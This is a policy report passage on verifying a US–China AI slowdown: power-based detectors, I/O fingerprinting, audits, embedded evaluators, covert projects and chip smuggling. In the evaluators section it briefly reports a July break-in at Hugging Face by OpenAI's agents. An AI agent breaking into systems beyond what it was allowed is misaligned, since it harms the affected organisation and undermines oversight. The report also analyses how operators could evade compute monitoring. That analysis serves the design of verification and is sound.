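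That false-alarm rate would be far too high for a large site. If 100,000 chips each raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get more than 11,000 an hour. They would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising alarms at once, which a large training run should cause. Kimpson tested the detector on only one chip, and not against an operator who adapts to it. The detector also needs a recording of permitted work. If the operator corrupts that recording, the detector can miss hidden training without any sign of failure, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely.

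### Checking the records

A power reading can't identify the model a chip is running, so the operator must also keep records of what its chips do. Most proposals let inspectors check these records without reading them all. A device on the data centre's outside connection computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of all data entering or leaving. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the data, but any later change to the data would produce a different fingerprint. The inspectors keep the fingerprints and the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspectors choose records at random, and the operator must produce the matching data and repeat the computation in a sealed facility that releases only a verdict.

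In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify a device of this kind, including ways to stop either side from using it to smuggle information out. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device is meant to make it infeasible to get the results of a forbidden run out of the building through the monitored cables. It would not directly prevent the run itself, and guards would still have to make sure that there were no other cables.

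A few hundred random checks can detect even a small share of false records. If a share p of the records is false, the chance that n checks all miss the false ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. *If you can't trust then verify*, a LessWrong post about Cankaya's work, gives the resulting rule that after n clean checks, inspectors can be 95 percent confident that less than 3/n of the traffic is in violation. Three hundred clean checks would put the limit at 1 percent, whatever the size of the data centre. If inspectors made that many checks every day, an operator who falsified 1 percent of its records would have about a 5 percent chance of passing for a day, and less than one chance in a billion of passing for a week.

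The bigger danger is work that never enters the records. Inspectors could look for it with compute accounting, adding up the chip-hours the declared work needed and comparing the total with what the site could have supplied. If too few hours are left over for a forbidden run, the site passes. Scher and Thiergart also suggest restricting the cables between groups of chips. Chips in a training run constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a chip that answers a text query sends out little more than words. A group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and very slow links to everything else could serve customers but not efficiently join a large training run. They think this would take only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

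Re-running a computation is useful only if an honest operator gets the same answer twice. AI chips round numbers, so small differences in how they organise the work can change the result. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that auditors can reproduce outputs exactly on Nvidia hardware if the operator records details such as the chip type, the exact model, the software versions and how it divided the work among chips. The method does not slow the chips down, but it excludes software that uses one particular class of operations.

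Training is harder to check, because thousands of chips work together for long stretches, and repeating even one stretch to check it could occupy the entire data centre. Under a strict halt, inspectors could avoid this problem by showing that verified inference accounts for nearly all of a site's chip-hours, leaving too few for a large training run. But Plan A lets companies keep training under a rising ceiling, so its inspectors would have to check the training itself.

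Cryptographers are working on a way for the operator to prove mathematically that it did the computation as declared, so nobody has to re-run it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measures the overhead of such proofs for inference and small training jobs and lists seven problems to solve before they become practical. Re-running is closer to use. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot with network taps on a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes.

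### Processors attached to chips

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) that Aarne and Petrie discuss would move the checks from the edge of the data centre to the individual chip. In the more robust design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the guarantee processor has direct access to the data flowing through the chip, so it does not have to rely on what the chip reports. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work, and a secure enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tried to open the enclosure.

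In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Some chips already have a related feature, Confidential Computing, which runs an agreed program on private data and releases only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot safety test with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions, so these versions are a poor defence against a government.

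### Auditors inside the companies

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that a deal needs none of this equipment. Choussat and Khoja, researchers at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. Inspectors would have access to the buildings and read-only access to messages, work logs, code and compute-use records, and they could question staff about their work. Companies already log their experiments and computing jobs, so inspectors could use the existing systems and have AI agents search the logs for suspicious activity.

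People with this access could enforce rules that can't be enforced with power meters, such as limits on how long AI agents work on AI research without supervision or on the skills a company teaches a model after its initial training. They would also have a better chance of telling genuine safety research from forbidden work. Choussat and Khoja think this access could sustain a slowdown for many years while engineers develop better equipment.

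The nearest existing arrangement is the embedded evaluator, the outsider with continuing access that Amodei proposed in September. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external testers have usually seen a model shortly before its release, but the worst failures may occur while a company is still using it internally. Apollo, which wants to do this work itself, cites the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which happened much earlier in development than the usual tests.

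Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had begun to receive employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by UA.News (*Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic may ask it to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised.

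Anthropic gave independent researchers access about a month after promising it, which supports Choussat and Khoja's claim that auditors can start quickly. It is weaker evidence on whether a few auditors could catch a determined cheat. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. Anthropic also invited these evaluators, whereas a treaty inspector would work for a rival government and would need to see some of the material that Anthropic may withhold even from METR's readers.

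In China, regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of a company that offers generative AI to the public, Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 also asks developers to validate safety during training, but it is only guidance. No independent evaluator has a right to continuing access while a model is in development. The binding rules might therefore miss a powerful model that a company kept for internal use, which a slowdown would need to cover. To cover such models, China would have to create a new right of access, and the United States would have to replace voluntary arrangements with a binding one.

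Whistleblowers could report what auditors miss. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but the programmes' value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Employees also need to know what they may say to an outsider. Formosa Deportiva's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, describes a dispute over OpenAI's firing of three employees. Two of them believed they were fired for communicating with outside evaluators. OpenAI rejected their account and said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. An agreement would need a protected, confidential channel for reports, but it would be difficult to guarantee protection to someone who exposed their own government's programme.

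### A deal before the equipment is ready

Checking could fail because leaders want a deal before the equipment is ready. Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research and development. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, estimates that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, using purpose-built devices and a data centre that both sides had verified. Plan A's estimate of one or two years is at the optimistic end. All of these estimates depend on somebody doing the work. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reports that about 40 people attended the field's first workshop of its kind, and that the field is short of talent and money. Mainland China had essentially no research community working on AI treaty verification.

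The cost of the equipment should be a smaller obstacle. According to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. For a $10 billion data centre, that would be $10 million to $100 million. These are advocates' estimates for a system that nobody has yet run at scale. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* sets a looser target of less than 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent.

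Governments that had to act early could make up for missing technology by granting more access. Scher and Thiergart make this point to show that a deal is possible even now. Whole-lab inspection is the extreme case. But an early deal would therefore expose the most secrets when the two governments had the least experience of working together.

### Proving compliance without weakening security

In Coe and Vaynman's account of why arms control is rare, a state will sign an agreement only if it can see enough of its rival's weapons to be confident that the rival is complying. If that takes more transparency than the rival can safely allow, the two sides won't reach one, even when both would prefer to stop arming.

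How badly this affects an AI deal depends on what inspectors need to see. Chip counts and locations are relatively safe to share. An enemy could use them to choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Plan A even relies on this exposure, because each side must be able to destroy the other's newer data centres.

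Records of what the chips do are much more sensitive. Unlike an inspector who counts missiles, one who copies a model's parameters leaves with the thing being inspected. The leading country would also lose more from leaks. In Gan's model, leaks would spread knowledge to the follower faster, which would give the leader less time to respond to a breakout. In this respect, Coe and Vaynman's argument fits AI better than it fits many weapons.

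Choussat and Khoja reply that inspectors would reveal little that spies can't already get. Employees move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards, and governments can bribe staff or break into networks. This argument is reasonable for research ideas, which are hard to contain, but weaker for the models themselves, which a company can guard more closely. Amodei's proposal to slow down comes with measures to prevent the theft of models, so he does not treat it as inevitable. American officials who share his view would see whole-lab inspection as a large concession.

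Nuclear inspectors sometimes avoided the problem by measuring a single physical property. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, though the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors needed a physical measurement to tell them apart. Power readings could similarly distinguish AI training from inference without revealing the model. However, the same paper warns that no comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will cause harm. A limit on computing operations is therefore easier to check confidentially than a limit on capability, which would require inspectors to test the model itself.

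### Equipment that both sides can trust

Sealed facilities and monitoring chips would reduce the loss of secrets only if both governments trusted them. The inspected country would fear that the equipment was spying on it, and the inspecting country would worry that its rival had tampered with the results. Such suspicion has precedents. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Manufacturers can also alter chips in ways that ordinary inspection would not reveal.

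One solution is for each side to make its own guarantee processor. In Aarne and Petrie's version, all data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. They suggest that the duplication might raise the extra cost from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price, which they consider tolerable. The two sides would still need an enclosure they both trusted, or several nested ones made by different countries. Inspectors would also take random samples from the production line. If someone slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, inspectors who tested one in every thousand devices would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one compromised device, and they would then have to recognise the flaw.

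Cankaya's system is designed to avoid shared chips. A passive optical splitter, which contains no electronics, sends the same light signal to both countries' computers. Each country processes its copy on hardware it made itself, and the two countries compare results. They don't need to agree on a trustworthy processor, but people still have to watch who enters the building, inspect the wiring and make sure that no device is transmitting in secret. Even then, a mismatch could come from a hardware fault instead of cheating, and the two sides would need an agreed way to find out which.

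Verification by equipment therefore needs inspectors on site too, and Choussat and Khoja expect better equipment to come after the auditors they propose. A practical deal could begin with chip counts and broad human access, then narrow that access as the equipment proved reliable. The two governments could start testing equipment together before they agreed on any limit. American and Soviet scientists did something similar in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, measuring nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. An AI equivalent could use a small cluster with no valuable models on it, so that each side could attack the other's devices without risking its own secrets.

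## Secret projects outside the declared sites

Power meters and resident auditors cover only declared data centres, so a government could still run a covert project elsewhere. The AI Futures Project modelled such a project in China and put its chance of success below 10 percent, because it would probably be too slow to win before someone found it. The estimate depends on a good count of the world's AI chips. No such count exists for China, where smugglers have delivered hundreds of thousands of chips.

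### What a covert project needs

A project large enough to matter would need hundreds of thousands of chips. Only a few factories can make them, so nearly every chip appears in a manufacturer's records, and investigators can compare what a customer bought with what it has installed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to press reports, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 or so may not have gone to China, but investigators had reason to ask where they were.

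Mismatched trade statistics can also point to smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. A covert project would also have to buy servers, transformers and cooling equipment, and any supplier might notice an odd order. BIS, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, already publishes guidance to help companies recognise schemes for diverting chips.

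Electricity use is harder to hide than a purchase. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or roughly twice that with its share of the server and cooling, so 500,000 of them would need around 700 megawatts, the output of a large power station. Newer chips do more work per watt. Chinese chips do less per watt than Nvidia's current ones, according to Tom's Hardware, so a site using them would need more power for the same compute. Almost all the power a site uses becomes heat, which it has to release into air or water. Satellites can photograph construction, power lines and cooling equipment, and some can measure heat. Building underground or beside existing industry would make the images harder to interpret, but the site would still need power and cooling.

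The project would also need some of the few people who can do frontier work, and colleagues abroad may notice if they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred that the United States was working on an atomic bomb partly because American journals had stopped printing papers on fission. Staff can also talk, defect or use a phone that a foreign intelligence service is monitoring.

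All these risks build up over time. If the chance of discovery is d each year, the chance of staying hidden for n years is (1 − d)ⁿ. A project with a 10 percent annual chance of discovery has a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years undetected, and at 20 percent a year that falls to 11 percent. If a project needs a decade, inspectors therefore don't need a high chance of finding it in any one year.

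### Plan A's hidden Chinese project

In one branch of the AI Futures Project's scenario, the Chinese Communist Party builds a covert project beneath a hydroelectric power station and equips it with smuggled chips. Kokotajlo describes the exercise in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. His team estimated how much power the site would need, how the chips would reach it and how fast its research would go.

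Plan A's supplement on covert projects assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both China's diversion and the United States' side of the plan are carried out competently. On these assumptions, it estimates that China could obtain 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (80 percent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is the compute of about 1.5 million H100 chips, before any allowance for later detection. The branch itself uses a smaller project, equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, in a world that has the equivalent of about 200 million at the start of 2029.

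The hidden share would shrink if the declared stock kept growing. The table below assumes that the declared stock doubles every year and that the covert project gets no new chips.

| Time since the deal | Declared stock (H100-equivalents) | 500,000 hidden chips as a share | 1.5 million hidden chips as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 million | 0.25% | 0.75% |
| 2 years | 800 million | 0.06% | 0.19% |
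| 5 years | 6.4 billion | 0.008% | 0.02% |

This is one reason Plan A lets compute grow while holding back research on algorithms. Unlike a new data centre, a new algorithm can leak to a covert project, especially under Plan A's rule that companies publish their research. If the declared stock stayed at 200 million, the hidden share would stay at 0.25 or 0.75 percent. And if the two countries dismantled their data centres, as some supporters of a full halt propose, even 100,000 hidden chips might give their owner a large advantage.

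The AI Futures Project expects the covert project to have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. In Gan's model, quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research, so the covert project would work at about 18 percent of those laboratories' speed. Development that took a leading laboratory 18 months would take it a little over eight years. Alexander reports in *Introducing Plan A* that a country that hid 1.5 percent of its compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. It is plausible that the project would need more than eight years, because a laboratory in an open race would keep adding chips and the covert project could not.

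To win, a covert project would have to stay hidden and also progress fast enough, and the group puts the chance of doing both at less than 10 percent. For the narrower goal of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, the group's best guess is around 10 percent. It concludes that a covert project would not be worth attempting.

The group says that it remains substantially uncertain about these numbers and that many of its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario. Timewell, a company blog that explains the scenario, notes that the group was still updating the supplements in late September 2026, so the group's current figures may differ.

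The planned pause is a weak point in the argument. Until the mid-2030s, a covert project has to catch companies that are still advancing. The declared projects then stop at expert level for about five years, which could let a covert one overtake them. The AI Futures Project replies that by 2040 lie detectors and better auditing would make both sides very confident that no covert project existed, and that even without them a project of that size would very likely have been discovered. But no reliable lie detector exists, so much of the confidence about the late 2030s depends on someone inventing one.

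A small team might also find a far more efficient way to build AI, which would make its lack of chips matter much less. Defenders of Plan A answer that researchers with much less compute than the leading laboratories have rarely made such leaps. Kokotajlo replies more broadly that if a hidden site could reach superintelligence in two years, the largest laboratories could get there in a few months without a deal, so anyone who fears hidden sites should fear an unrestricted race even more. This is a good argument against doing nothing, but the agreement would still be dangerous if small clusters were that powerful.

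### Could a project pay even if it fails?

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China would benefit from signing the deal and cheating even if its covert project failed, because slowing the United States could be a goal in itself.

But the United States would also slow down if China complied. Cheating adds a small chance of victory and a larger chance of exposure, so the choice depends on what happens if the project is exposed. Gan's illustrative payoffs were 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for a successful breakout and 1.0 for a race. If the project has a 10 percent chance of success and failure always leads to a race, cheating is worth 0.1 × 3.2 + 0.9 × 1.0, or about 1.2, less than half the value of complying. If the deal continues after a failure with no consequences, cheating is worth 0.1 × 3.2 + 0.9 × 2.5, or about 2.6, slightly more than complying before subtracting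 the cost of the failed project. The objection is therefore right if the United States would tolerate what it found, perhaps because it valued the deal too much to risk it.

A covert project could also serve as insurance against the deal collapsing. The AI Futures Project thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously degrade by the time a covert project might reach expert level. A government that shared this view might want a hidden team ready, even if it did not plan to break the deal first. Its rival could not easily tell such a reserve from a breakout. The estimate of less than 10 percent is for the chance of winning in secret and does not account for this motive.

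### How many chips are already missing from the records

The best evidence on hidden chips comes from those smuggled into China in breach of American export controls. Most smuggled chips are probably not part of any secret state project. Selling them is legal inside China, and dealers have advertised them on online marketplaces. But an inventory based on Nvidia's sales records would list smuggled chips in the wrong country or omit them.

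Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's compute and about a third of China's, which implies that China has around 2 million H100-equivalents in total.

Epoch AI reached this figure by averaging draws from two estimates. For the first, it added up public allegations about chips that had left legitimate supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for most of that total, Megaspeed and an American prosecution of employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI lowered the total to allow for errors in the allegations, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second,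 it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each might sell and allowed for chips that never passed through a dealer, which gave about 700,000.

The two methods agree, which is encouraging, but both depend on guesses. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected between 10 and 80 percent of diversion, with a median of 25 percent, a figure it based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. It says the evidence does not allow a confident choice within that range.

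Earlier estimates are lower, though their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS (2025) calculated that smuggling supplied between 1 and 40 percent of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 percent. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's estimate is higher partly because it assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer, more powerful Blackwell generation.

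The uncertainty about how many chips were smuggled is a bigger problem for an agreement than the central estimate. Epoch AI's low and high estimates differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the size of the covert project in Plan A's scenario. If China declared its smuggled chips but left out 500,000 of them, American officials could not detect the omission from the total alone. An honest declaration might look suspicious for the same reason. Beijing may not know where all the chips are either, because private dealers imported and sold them.

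The chips already smuggled matter less as the world's compute grows. If all 660,000 stayed hidden until 2029, their share would fall from 3 percent to about 0.3 percent, given Plan A's forecast of 200 million chips worldwide by then. But smuggling continues, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024.

Some chips are also outside China but under Chinese control. Chinese companies can buy through subsidiaries in Southeast Asia, where orders have surged. FDD (2026), a policy brief from the hawkish Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, says it is unclear how many chips they have bought this way. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out chips that stay abroad, even if Chinese customers rent them. A declaration would have to specify whether such chips count toward the country where they are located or the country whose companies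 own or use them. Otherwise both governments could leave them out.

China's own chips would be even harder for Americans to trace, since Nvidia's records don't cover them. There are few of them for now. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. But even 1 percent of Nvidia's 2028 output could be several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, about as much as the modelled project needs, if the world's stock is to reach 200 million by 2029. The stock would have to roughly double in 2028 to get there.

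Chinese negotiators would also have reason to worry about hidden chips. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that about 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. If those shares held in 2029 and the US government hid 1.5 percent of the country's chips, the hidden chips would amount to about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, more than a tenth of China's total AI compute. American secrecy would be harder to keep in one respect, because private companies own most of the chips and their staff can talk to reporters, but that might not reassure China enough.

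### Two violations and how they came to light

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it while expanding its own weapons programme, which operated behind a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat and came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a leak, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed this explanation. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

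The Soviet Union, which controlled its people tightly, therefore kept a very large programme secret for about fifteen years, despite a fatal accident. Other governments had evidence, but no right to visit the laboratory and settle the question. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured American sites in 1991. Inspections might have exposed the programme and also weakened the Soviet case for continuing it. A large AI project is harder to hide in one respect, because it needs rare chips and a power station, while a germ laboratory uses little power and can look like a vaccine factory.

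Outside monitoring worked for CFC-11, an ozone-destroying chemical once common in insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required countries to end production by 2010. Scientists had been measuring CFC-11 in the air for decades, and in May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that since 2012 its concentration had been falling only about half as fast as before, so someone was probably making it again. A year later Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 percent of the new emissions to eastern China. Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam manufacturers that admitted using the chemical. China tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions were back to roughly their level before the increase.

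The monitors succeeded because they didn't depend on China's cooperation and had years of measurements from before the violation. But about six years passed between the first rise in emissions and the published warning, while in Gan's example a country has at most 12 months to detect and answer a breakout. AI training also releases nothing comparable to CFC-11, which air carries across borders to distant instruments. The closest equivalent may be trade records, since a smuggled chip passes through several countries that each keep their own.

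### Keeping track of the chips

Plan A would register new chips at the factory, where auditors from both countries would record each one and confirm that it goes to a licensed data centre. The stock of chips grows so fast that registered chips would soon provide most of the world's compute. If the stock doubled every year, chips made before registration began would be an eighth of the total after three years. A covert project would also struggle to replace chips that failed. At a failure rate of 5 percent a year, it would lose about 40 percent of its chips in ten years. Registration would require manufacturers to reveal their customers to a rival government, and China to let Americans into the factories it has built to escape American control.

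Registration can't account for chips that already exist, so the two governments would also need a baseline count. Even a count that was off by only 1 percent could miss 2 million H100-equivalents in a stock of 200 million, which is more than Plan A's median estimate for a covert project. The count should start well before a deal, because a government that expects a deal could begin hiding chips early, as the Chinese government does in Plan A's model. The United States could begin alone by requiring chip sellers and cloud companies to identify their customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without such a rule the US government can't know how China uses American compute.

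Owners of smuggled chips would be more willing to declare them if they could keep them. The Commerce Department has already issued guidance letting companies that bought controlled hardware without a licence keep using it until further notice. FDD criticises the guidance out of concern that weak enforcement helps Chinese firms obtain chips while China's military is trying to use more AI. An amnesty limited to registered chips would at least provide information, but smugglers might expect another one later. A firm deadline, followed by confiscation of unregistered chips, would reduce that risk.

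Some evidence will have to come from insiders. An engineer who exposes a secret state project may be committing treason, so a confidential reporting channel would not be enough. An agreement could also promise asylum to whistleblowers and their families. China would probably see that as an invitation to defect, and the United States might object just as strongly if the engineer were American.

Satellite images, customs data and intercepted messages would be more useful if governments pooled them, since one country may see the purchase and another the construction. But intelligence services rarely share evidence that would reveal a source, least of all with the country they are watching. Independent analysts can help because they can publish their methods. Epoch AI, for example, has estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity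 of the largest American one. A hidden site would be much harder to find than Horinger, which is publicly known. The two governments could still fund several such groups in third countries, and give inspectors the right to visit an undeclared site when the published evidence looked strong enough.

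## Countries and developers outside the agreement

Even if the United States and China declared every chip they owned, a developer in a third country could catch up with them and defeat the purpose of the slowdown. Scher and colleagues think this would take a couple of years if nobody enforced the limits elsewhere. The best defence is to control advanced chips, because an outsider needs them and only a few companies, mostly in countries allied to the United States, can supply them or the machines that make them. Chip controls do much less to contain open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run or modify them.

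### Who could catch up

In 2025 the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* put the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at 5 percent. That leaves about 10 percent outside the US and China. Epoch AI's estimates would leave about 18 percent. If even the smaller share held until 2029, when Plan A's scenario has 200 million H100-equivalents in the world, outsiders would have about 20 million. That is forty times as many as the scenario's covert Chinese project has, although they would be spread across many countries and companies.

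Mid-sized economies could pool their resources to build frontier models. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), an Oxford report, argues that European and other data centres could probably produce such models together within a few years, but that keeping up afterwards would take much more investment. A slowdown would make keeping up easier, because the frontier would move slowly or stand still. Skilled people are also available. According to the Paris Peace Forum, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

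A rough calculation supports the estimate of a couple of years. Gan's rule is that four times the compute doubles the pace of research. The European Union has a fifteenth of America's compute, so it would work at about 26 percent of the American pace and need just under two years to make six months' worth of American progress. This calculation overstates Europe's pace by treating each side's compute as a single research project, but it also leaves out anything Europe could learn from published work.

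Others doubt that the middle powers could compete at the frontier. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that their most realistic opening is in physical and industrial AI, such as robotics. Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that no country besides the US and China can really do much with AI. The Oxford estimate also includes planned data centres, which would need imported chips, so it shows what outsiders could do if suppliers kept selling to them.

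A company could also move abroad to escape the limits. Its researchers could emigrate and take a copy of its best model on a few hard drives, but its data centres would stay behind. It would need a huge number of chips in its new country to keep developing frontier models, so chip export controls would restrain it more than rules about where it is registered. The MIRI draft requires each party to stop prohibited work within its borders and jurisdiction. Negotiators would need to specify whether this covers foreign subsidiaries and citizens working abroad.

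### An outsider as grounds to leave

A country or developer outside the agreement could cause it to collapse even before catching up with the United States and China. As the outsider got closer, each party would gain less from holding back and might decide to build superintelligence itself rather than let a third country do so. Either party might also suspect that the outsider was working for the other. If a laboratory in Britain or Japan advanced with American staff and money, China could reasonably question whether the United States was slowing down at all.

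A country or developer outside the agreement could also give one of the parties a pretext for leaving. When the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, it cited threats from other states and from terrorists, and did not accuse Russia, the other party, of a breach. Similarly, a government that wanted to end an AI slowdown could cite a large new data centre in the Gulf, and its rival would struggle to tell whether its concern was sincere.

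The London Naval Treaty of 1930 offered an alternative to withdrawal. France and Italy did not accept its limits on smaller warships, so the treaty let the United States, Britain and Japan exceed those limits if an outsider's shipbuilding threatened their security. A country that did so had to notify the other two, which could then build proportionately more. An AI agreement could likewise raise its limit for both parties by a set amount once they confirmed that an outsider had reached it. This might save the agreement, but how fast the two countries advanced would then depend on the least cautious developer in the world.

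### The supply chain as veto and leverage

As of 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, made around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants could make most AI chips. Two or three companies dominated high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to the processor. The largest of these companies are in South Korea.

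An outsider could not quickly replace these suppliers. It could keep using the chips it already had, but AI chips typically last only a few years, so its stock would shrink if nobody sold it more.

The same concentration gives the supplier states a veto. If the Netherlands let ASML sell to outsiders, or Taiwan refused to admit auditors, Washington and Beijing could not account for all new chips. A supplier could therefore ask for something in return for cooperating, such as a say in the rules or, in Taiwan's case, a promise about its security. *Introducing Plan A* describes the other chipmaking countries as client states on very short leashes, which probably underrates their bargaining power.

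The United States already has influence over these countries. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes how Washington aligned its export controls with those of the Netherlands and Japan and made industrial pacts with Taiwan and South Korea. Pax Silica itself is an American initiative to secure the supplies needed for AI. By June 2026 its members included the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). But CEPA's *Pax Silica* criticises the group's vague commitments and says that "America First" ideology gives partners little reassurance. Although these governments joined an American-led group, under a slowdown they would be asked to admit Chinese auditors to their factories, which none of them has agreed to do.

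Taiwan is a particular difficulty because China would not sign a treaty that treated it as a state. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* reports that Taiwan supported Pax Silica but does not list Taiwan among the signatories. Scher and colleagues propose copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it accepts international inspections through a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

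China could apply pressure too. It supplies 90 percent of the world's processed rare earths, which chipmaking depends on, according to Fortune's *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica AI* (2025). If China's own chipmakers improved, they could also sell to countries that America's allies had cut off, so controlling the supply of chips would work only if Beijing gave up those sales.

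### Getting outsiders to accept the limits

Both the MIRI draft and Plan A start with the United States and China and expand from there, but they offer other countries different terms.

| | MIRI draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Later members | As many countries as possible | All other countries, as observers with little real vote |
| Who decides | A US–China council acting by consensus, which may add members | Governments bargaining case by case, with more weight for the powerful |
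| Reward for joining | The right to own and make AI chips under monitoring | Data centres, access to AI systems and a share of the wealth they create |
| Cost of staying out | No AI chips or chipmaking equipment, then sanctions or disruption | No chips, which go only to licensed customers |
| Open-weight models | Existing ones remain in use; a ban on large modifications | A ban on new advanced ones |

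The draft by Scher and colleagues relies most on controlling supply. Members would normally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the equipment to make them. They would also need permission to sell other advanced chips, including those in phones. Non-members could still rent monitored chips inside member countries, though the draft's commentary suggests ending this if necessary. Even members would need American and Chinese consent to buy chipmaking equipment, in case a country joined, built factories and then withdrew.

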